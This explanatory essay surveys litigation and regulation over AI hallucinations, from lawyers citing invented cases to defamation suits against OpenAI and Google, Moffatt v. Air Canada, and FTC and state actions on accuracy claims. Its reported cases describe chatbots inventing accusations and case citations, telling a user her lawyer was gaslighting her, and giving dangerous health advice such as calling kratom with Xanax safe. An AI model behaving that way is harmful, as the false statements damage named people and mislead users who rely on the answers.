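Because of the dishonesty exclusion, a lawyer's coverage can depend on what the lawyer does after learning that the cited cases are false. *AI Hallucinations and Legal Malpractice* argues that a lawyer who promptly tells the court and corrects the filing has only been negligent. If the lawyer keeps presenting the cases as real, a court may later find an intent to mislead, and the insurer can refuse to pay. In *Mata*, Castel's findings of bad faith rested partly on what the lawyers did after Avianca questioned the cases, so those findings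 would have given an insurer evidence for refusing to pay.

The law firm Butler Snow responded very differently when citations from ChatGPT in an Alabama prison case proved false. It apologised and hired another firm to check its lawyers' earlier work, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Twenty-eight lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other false ones. The judge still removed three Butler Snow lawyers from the case, but an insurer would find it hard to allege dishonesty after a response like this.

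Under the exclusion, the more dishonestly a lawyer behaves, the less likely the insurer is to pay, so the client may be left with a judgment that the lawyer can't afford. The suspended Ohio lawyer, for example, still owed money on a malpractice judgment, according to Court News Ohio.

Some insurers have gone further and excluded AI itself. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that Hamilton began introducing broad exclusions in 2024. Berkley drafted one that applies to any incident "arising out of, or attributable to" AI, even when the use of AI is only alleged. Read literally, that wording could remove cover for an ordinary mistake in a letter drafted with a chatbot, even if an associate used the chatbot without the firm's knowledge.

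Such exclusions were still uncommon in May 2026. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that most policies did not mention AI, and that some insurers had instead set a lower payout limit for AI-related claims. One source expected firms to start demanding explicit cover as soon as an insurer refused a large claim under a policy that did not mention AI. No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a lawyer's policy covers a malpractice claim over hallucinations, according to *AI Hallucinations and Legal Malpractice*.

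### Consultants and clinicians

The same four elements apply to other professions, though a contract can sometimes give the client an easier remedy. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for an Australian government department on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o model, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

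The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That would have made a negligence claim difficult, because the department would have needed to show that the false references led it to a worse decision. But a customer who pays for a properly researched report and gets one with invented sources has received less than it paid for, whatever it later decides. A partial refund compensates for that without requiring proof of what would have happened otherwise. Because the matter ended in a refund, no court decided whether Deloitte had been negligent.

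Doctors increasingly use AI to transcribe consultations and summarise records. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that some medical transcription products use. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. One mentioned "hyperactivated antibiotics", which do not exist. An invented mention of a real drug or a wrong dose would be more dangerous, because a pharmacist or another doctor might act on it.

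A clinician who signs a note without reading it has probably breached the standard of care if the note contains an obvious error. The patient must also show that someone relied on the false entry and that this caused an injury. The case may be hard to prove if the software has deleted the recording, since the transcript may be the only detailed account of what the patient said.

In 2025 *Fortune* reported that a London patient was invited to diabetes screening because an AI-generated summary of his records wrongly listed diabetes. The health service said that a staff member had noticed the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. That looks like a breach of duty, but an unnecessary appointment is a small loss. If a doctor had prescribed insulin because of the same entry, the patient could have been seriously harmed and would have had a much stronger claim.

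### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

A professional who has to pay for an AI error often can't recover the money from the company that made the tool, because the contract prevents it. Insurance Insider US reports, citing the insurance firm Testudo, that makers of legal AI tools pass liability to the law firms that use them, on the basis that the firms review the output before anyone else sees it. People outside the contract aren't bound by those terms, and one of them has sued.

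In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed a complaint against OpenAI over legal help ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024 and promised not to pursue it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which a judge denied, and then dozens of filings in a second lawsuit.

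One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that does not exist. The cited volume and page belong to a case about overtime pay. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, ChatGPT produced a summary with the same citation and year.

The insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. This is not a malpractice claim, because Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent and never OpenAI's client. *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* (Brown, 2026) reports that the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

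The interference claim requires that OpenAI knew about the settlement contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot know or intend anything. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon Life then shifted its argument from the chatbot to the company, alleging that OpenAI trained the model and monitored the chats. This addresses the objection that software has no intentions, but Nippon Life still has to prove that people at OpenAI knew about this settlement.

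Causation is also a problem. By Nippon Life's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement several days before she consulted ChatGPT. The judge who refused to reopen the case attributed her motion to "second thoughts". ChatGPT did not give her the idea, though it may have strengthened her resolve and certainly made the filings easier to produce.

OpenAI disputes the claim of unlicensed practice by arguing that ChatGPT is not a "person" under the Illinois statute. Kalish points out that a different Illinois law, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services and seems a more natural fit, but Nippon Life did not include it in the complaint. He also notes a tension in OpenAI's defence, which presents ChatGPT both as a tool that improves access to justice and as a predictor of words that can't practise law. The two descriptions are compatible,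 since a printed book of legal forms also helps people without practising law, though a book does not read a client's letter and recommend a response.

The invented case plays only a small part in the lawsuit. Nippon Life's main loss is the cost of answering dozens of filings, which it would have borne even if every citation had been real. A victory for Nippon Life would therefore do little to settle whether developers are liable for hallucinations, and a defeat would leave open a claim that the product itself was defective. The lawsuit was still pending on 9 October 2026, with the two sides arguing over OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

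## Who answers for a false statement about a person or company

A chatbot's false statement can harm someone who has never used the chatbot. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell an employer that a job applicant once went to prison for fraud. The applicant has no contract with the developer and did not rely on the answer, so the usual claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage the reputation of a person or company.

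The elements of defamation vary by country and by American state. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the first five below for Delaware. American constitutional law adds a requirement of fault.

| Element | What the claimant must show | The difficulty when a model wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| Defamatory statement | A false statement of fact that damages reputation | Readers may not take a chatbot's reply as fact |
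| Publication | Someone other than the claimant received it | Replies are often private and vary, so the claimant may not know who saw them |
| Reference to the claimant | The statement is about the claimant | Little, if the reply gives a name |
| Understanding | A recipient would grasp the damaging meaning | The recipient may know that chatbots invent things |
| Injury | Lost business, damaged standing or distress | A recipient who disbelieved the reply may have done nothing |
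| Fault | The publisher was careless, or knew the statement was false | Nobody at the company wrote the sentence or read it first |

A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant, with or without spite, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

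### A reader who did not believe it

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly replied that Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, was accused of embezzling its money.

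Riehl did not believe ChatGPT's accusation. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the reply as "actual facts".

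Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would hallucinate. The court said this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut the OpenAI expert's description of the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. He also admitted he had suffered no loss.

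The case had so many weaknesses that it is a poor guide to stronger cases. An employer who had never heard of hallucinations might have believed the same sentence. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI is also large enough to set the standard for its industry, so it will nearly always meet it. That advantage would shrink if a claimant's expert could show, for instance, that a rival's product checks criminal accusations against a source before displaying them.

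### What Starbuck v. Google decided

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI products made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The statements include accusations of rape, a criminal record and involvement in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not claim that they are true. Starbuck uses 2023 statements by Bard, Google's first chatbot, only as evidence that Google knew about the problem, although Claims Journal (2026) describes the case as being about Bard.

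On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks only whether he could possibly win. Google assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams did not decide that question. The ruling lets Starbuck collect evidence from Google but does not hold Google liable.

Google first argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. He alleged that two people had approached him about accusations they had read, and that his children and colleagues had seen some. He also alleged that output from Google's AI put the number of users who had been given false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the AI unreliable while asking the court to believe this figure. Adams answered that the figure could be true, and that at this stage she had to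 draw inferences in Starbuck's favour, including that some of those users had received the statements in the lawsuit. She added that he might find this hard to prove later.

Google cited *Walters* to argue that readers would not have believed the output. Adams found the case unhelpful because the Georgia court had ruled on evidence about a particular reader, and nobody had yet gathered such evidence in Delaware. Starbuck also doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the output, because the test under Delaware law is only whether a recipient would understand its damaging meaning.

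The dispute over actual malice was harder, because the parties agreed to treat Starbuck as a public figure. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must eventually prove malice in the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck relied on letters he sent to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters. She reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the staff who police the output, who might then have done nothing. She was not convinced that Google's legal department was the wrong place to send them, because managing such a product is "certainly a team effort".

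Starbuck also alleged that the AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but let it stand pending evidence.

The letters are much better evidence than either confession, because they could show what people at Google knew. A chatbot does not normally have access to other users' conversations or its designers' motives, and it can easily invent a seven-digit number. Google's logs, if it kept them, would show who received what.

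### Customers who acted on it

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost business because people believed false information about it on Google. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. The government had never sued the company, but former customers said Google searches had led them to think it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

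Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, explains that large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to the state court in January 2026 because Google had asked too late. The ruling did not decide whether Google defamed anyone.

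If the customers repeat their explanation in court, Wolf River will have readers who believed the statement and a measurable loss, both of which Walters lacked. It must still show that customers left because of the false statement and not for another reason, such as price. It must also prove fault, though probably only negligence if it isn't a public figure.

A federal judge in Illinois has let part of a similar case go ahead. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, alleges that Google described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). He also alleges that Google repeated the statement in June 2026, long after he had complained. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just possible, so this case is somewhat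 better evidence than *Starbuck* that such claims can survive an early challenge.

### The Munich ruling

In an interim ruling on 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held that generated text is legally Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). The Delaware court did not need to examine that question.

The claimants were a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. They sued over two AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search links. In January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with a yes and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. The overview linked the publishers to other companies that it associated with subscription traps, and alleged that they often changed names to avoid identification.

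A sworn statement denied any connection with those companies, and Google offered no evidence of one. The overview's first listed source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers, so the overview was misgrounded as well as false.

German law distinguishes a direct interferer, whose own conduct causes the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that an ordinary search engine is an indirect interferer. It becomes liable for a page it links to only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

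The court treated Google as a direct interferer. The overview had answered the query in its own words and under its own headings, with a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do. Above all, it included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

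Google relied on a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, protected search engines from having to check pages before listing them. That court reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that their operators have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich court found that neither reason covered AI Overviews, because links already make the web usable and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. A 2013 decision on autocomplete did not help Google either, because an overview answers a question instead of suggesting one as autocomplete does.

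Hosting protection failed for a similar reason. The European Union's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that store other people's content, but the court had already found that this content was Google's own. It added that the Act in any case lets courts order a provider to stop a violation. The court was also concerned that victims would be left without a remedy. They could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would answer for the less obvious ones.

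Google's lawyers argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker normally remains liable even if listeners could discover the truth by further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview made complete sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also wrote that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

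Some of the statements were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. The court gave that protection less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm, did not express anyone's conviction, and rested on false facts. Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. It produced complaints from review sites, but the court held that unverified reviews by unknown users did not prove the claims. In an American case on a matter of public concern, the publishers would normally have had to prove that the claims were false.

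The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and declined to limit the order to Germany. It rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt-collection agency, which they had not disproved and which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other failed because the court found that neither overview accused them of selling subscriptions dishonestly and collecting debts. That finding is hard to reconcile with the first overview, which, as LG München I (2026) reproduces it, ends by warning of a known scam that does both.

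The publishers had an easier task than the American claimants in one respect: they wanted an injunction rather than money, and German law grants injunctions without proof of fault. The court therefore did not have to decide whether anyone at Google was to blame for the generated sentence.

### Google's reply and a different view from Berlin

Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026. In *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), a company spokesperson said Google invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews so that "the vast majority" of answers are accurate. That argument would matter in a negligence case, where the court considers how much care the company took, but it is weak against an order that concerns particular statements and does not depend on care.

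Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a view closer to Google's. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor complained that a search engine's AI features had infringed its trademarks in text about imitation fragrances. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the court rejected the claim because users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, and the operator provides only the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach, arguing that software writes each answer in response to a user's prompt, and that treating every answer as the operator's own statement would encourage operators to remove too much.

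The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the court asked whether the text was the operator's own commercial communication. The Munich case was about false accusations that the linked pages did not contain. A user who believed the Munich overview summarized other websites would have been mistaken, so that belief is a poor reason to excuse Google.

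Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging on the Munich approach. A Hamburg court applied the law on reputation to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and an appeal court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law in May 2026. The Berlin decision suggests it's too early to call the question settled. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give a more authoritative answer.

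### Section 230

American law protects websites from liability for what their users post more strongly than European law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If someone posts a lie on a forum, the victim can sue the person who posted it but generally not the forum, even if the forum knew about the lie. In Europe, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and fails to remove it.

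Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends on who provided the information. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A developer can argue that its model responds to a user's request by only rearranging what other people have written, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. A plaintiff can argue that the model composes new sentences, so the developer is at least partly responsible for creating them.

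The developer's argument is most convincing when a model closely repeats a false newspaper article, because the newspaper supplied the accusation, and least convincing when the model hallucinates. If Wolf River's complaint is right, no newspaper or website had accused the company of settling with the attorney general, so no other provider supplied the statement. The Munich court relied on the same distinction when it stressed that the linked pages did not contain the accusations.

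Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* settles whether Section 230 applies. In *Walters*, the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on other grounds. In *Starbuck*, Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case on damages, publication and actual malice, but not on Section 230. Google may have had tactical reasons for leaving it out, so the omission is not necessarily a concession.

Supporters of immunity fear that without it, companies would stop their models from discussing living people, even when the information is true and useful. Opponents can reply that Section 230 rests on the assumption that a defamed person can sue someone else, such as the forum user who wrote the post, whereas a person defamed by a hallucination may have no one to sue except the company.

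### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI and Google rely on warnings that their models make mistakes. Defamation depends on how a reasonable reader understands the words, and that reader also sees the warning on the screen. Someone who knows that an accusation may be invented has a reason to check it before acting on it, as Riehl did. Developers can also argue that no known method removes every error, so if courts gave warnings no weight, developers could face claims over mistakes that reasonable care would not have prevented.

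A general warning covers true and false sentences alike, so it doesn't help the reader pick out the false one. The person the statement is about never agreed to the warning and may never have seen it. A newspaper could not avoid liability by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories might be wrong. According to Eric Goldman's blog, if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, bringing this kind of lawsuit is pointless.

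Both arguments have merit because they concern different readers. A warning is good evidence of how an experienced user like Riehl understood a reply, but it can't establish how Wolf River's customers understood theirs. Adams took roughly this approach when she refused to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what they contained, how prominent they were, and whether people who asked about Starbuck saw them. A notice beside a particular accusation, stating that the software had found no source for it, should count for more than a standard line at the bottom of the page.

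Google also argued that its warnings showed an absence of malice. This argument is reasonable for an error nobody has reported, since a company that warns of mistakes is not pretending to be certain. It is much weaker once the company knows a particular statement is false, because a general warning does not correct that statement.

### Liability after a complaint

A complaint can give a company knowledge it lacked when its model first produced a statement. Walters never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which also prevented him from seeking punitive damages. Starbuck and Keene both say that they complained and that the false statements continued.

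The Munich publishers had a clearer record of their complaints to Google. Their lawyers wrote to the company on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they submitted. By the publishers' account, a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

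The Munich court suggested that a company might have to check an overview only after receiving a complaint. But these publishers had complained, and the court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this part of the ruling may affect search companies more than the finding that the statements were Google's own.

A duty that begins with a complaint has several advantages. The company does not have to predict every false sentence, because the complaint identifies the name and accusation to examine. The complaint also helps the victim prove what the company knew, which is otherwise very difficult when no employee wrote or read the text. If Section 230 does not apply, American courts could use the same evidence to decide whether the company was negligent or acted with actual malice.

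Companies have no single page to delete, because a model composes each reply afresh. Google told the Munich court that the disputed text no longer appeared after an update by machine learning. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the text again. People may also complain about statements that are true but embarrassing, so the company has to check whether a disputed statement is false. With a search overview, it can at least compare the statement with the linked pages. A chatbot that answers without searching has no such pages, so the company would have to investigate the facts itself.

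A company can respond to a false statement about a person by blocking the person's name altogether. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped replying when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Blocking a name prevents true statements about the person as well as false ones, and it affects everyone else with the same name.

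The main drawback for victims is delay. Wolf River learned of the problem only after customers had cancelled, so a duty that began with its complaint would not have covered those losses. An order to stop also provides no compensation for past losses, because it only prevents repetition.

A correction can be narrower than a block. By the time of the Munich judgment, searches for the publisher's name and "scam" had produced other overviews, which contained warnings not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business mentioned in a similar context.

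## Wrong answers to consumers and false claims of accuracy

A chatbot's false answer can also harm the person who asked the question. A customer who loses money by acting on the answer may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that other people reasonably rely on. A company commits a separate wrong if it advertises a tool as more accurate than it is, and a regulator can act against the advertisement without finding anyone who received a wrong answer.

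### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and Air Canada later refused a partial refund.

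The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers applied the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. The test requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that reliance caused a loss.

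Rivers found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The statement was misleading, as an Air Canada employee had already admitted by email. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He considered the chatbot part of the website, and held Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

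The finding of carelessness has the least support. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no evidence of how it was built or tested. He relied on the airline's failure to explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. That failure is a good reason to think Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how much care the airline took. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's expert evidence about its efforts to reduce errors helped defeat a negligence claim. A company with good testing records might therefore do better than Air Canada, although it would have to explain how its tests missed a simple question about its own refund policy.

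Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full price, so the loss was the difference between the two fares. Rivers awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two of the additions in the decision are wrong by C$10 each, and on the tribunal's own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

Other tribunals and courts do not have to follow the decision. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. The chatbot may have been following a script rather than using a language model, since the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rivers's reasoning covers all the information on a company's website, whatever software produced it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*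 (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools.

The decision also leaves open whether a company can protect itself by contract. Air Canada claimed that its terms excluded liability but did not submit them, so Rivers never had to interpret them.

Hedley expected many similar cases, but few have produced a published ruling. The sums are usually small, and a company can end the dispute with a refund. In April 2025, for example, an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor told a user that a subscription worked on only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and it apologised and refunded the user. The closest later rulings concern search summaries. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome one of these, the Munich decision against Google, as the kind of accountability that AI needs.

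Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to place the risk, at least at first, on businesses that use AI to deal with consumers. They think cases will be more complicated where one company develops a tool and another uses it.

### When the answer comes from the developer

It is harder to decide what reasonable care would require of a general chatbot's developer than of an airline, which knows its own refund rules. The chatbot answers questions on any subject, and its developer doesn't know the right answer to most of them.

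A lawsuit filed in July 2026 may test this. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that the man accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who ask about their health. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but in later conversations dropped that advice, suggested specific drugs and played down his symptoms.

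OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT gave the correct advice at the start. The man can reply that a patient may conclude he no longer needs a doctor when his chatbot stops recommending one and starts recommending drugs. He will also have to show that he delayed treatment because of ChatGPT and that earlier treatment would have reduced the harm.

American courts have generally been reluctant to hold publishers liable for wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because the publisher had no duty to verify the book's contents. OpenAI is in a weaker position than that publisher because its own software composed the answers, and did so for one person who had described his symptoms.

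### What makes an accuracy claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. It treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer lost money.

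An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company can therefore break the law by advertising an accuracy figure it has never tested, even if the figure later turns out to be right. The evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an advertisement says "tests show" something, the company must have those tests.

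DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer or employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents. Under an order that became final in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The lack of testing was enough, so the FTC did not have to find an invented case in any document.

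Workado advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing, although it marketed the product for much wider use. The agency also alleged that independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%. Guessing would score about 50% on an equal mix of human and AI text. The final order, in August 2025, requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

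The order is relevant to companies that advertise hallucination rates, even though a detector doesn't hallucinate. A rate measured on news articles is poor evidence for a product that summarises medical records, because the texts and the likely errors are different. Some companies have sold legal research tools as free of hallucination, a claim that is even harder to support because a single invented case disproves it.

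### Pieces Technologies and a rate of one in 100,000

Texas brought the first known case about an advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" one below one in 100,000, which is the same rate. In September 2024 the state's attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reports.

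So low a rate takes a great deal of evidence to support. If reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucination, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that

true rate < 3/n (approximately)

To support a claimed rate of less than one in 100,000, reviewers would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination. This assumes that the rate is a share of summaries. A share of sentences would require a different calculation, and the same errors would produce a lower rate. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination, so hospitals would still have errors to catch even if the claim were true.

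Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and signed a five-year assurance about its future conduct. The HIPAA Journal quotes the company as insisting that its rate was accurate and was "the sole focus" of the agreement. Since the case ended without a trial, nobody established the true rate.

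Under the assurance, Pieces must disclose in its advertising how it defines its accuracy measures, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have an independent auditor substantiate the measures. The audit is the better protection, because a definition lets a hospital see which errors count as "severe" but still requires it to trust the company's count.

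### The states' suits against OpenAI

In 2026, states turned from precise figures to general claims of reliability. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of the allegations concern children, suicide and violence, but all nine suits also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about a product that gives bad advice. (California's suit in November concerned cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).)

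The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes how OpenAI markets ChatGPT. One campaign showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and social media posts promoted it for managing health care. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

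Florida's evidence of wrong answers includes lawyers fined over invented cases, and some of the fines match those in *Mata* and *Noland*. Florida also cites incorrect tax advice in which ChatGPT told a user, "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant). The most serious example is the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to take kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax.

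Two of the studies in the complaint are weaker evidence than Florida suggests. The complaint cites research by the BBC and other broadcasters to show that AI chatbots make errors in about 45% of answers about world events. That figure covers four chatbots and includes answers with missing or misleading sources. The researchers found major inaccuracies in 20% of answers.

Florida also cites a medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which people using AI identified illnesses no more reliably than people without it. In one case, two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. But when the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, compared with less than 35% for people using the same models. Much of the failure therefore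 came from what people told the chatbots and how they understood the replies. The study still supports Florida's objection to the health advertising, because an ordinary user's result depends on that exchange as well as on the model.

The states filed the eight later suits separately, but the suits contain long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting its products as safe, and also of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". The examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states rely on their consumer protection laws.

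OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it would continue to add safeguards, according to *The Platformer*'s *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants states to make policy for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". In the statement, OpenAI mostly discussed protections for teenagers and did not answer the allegations about tax or medical advice.

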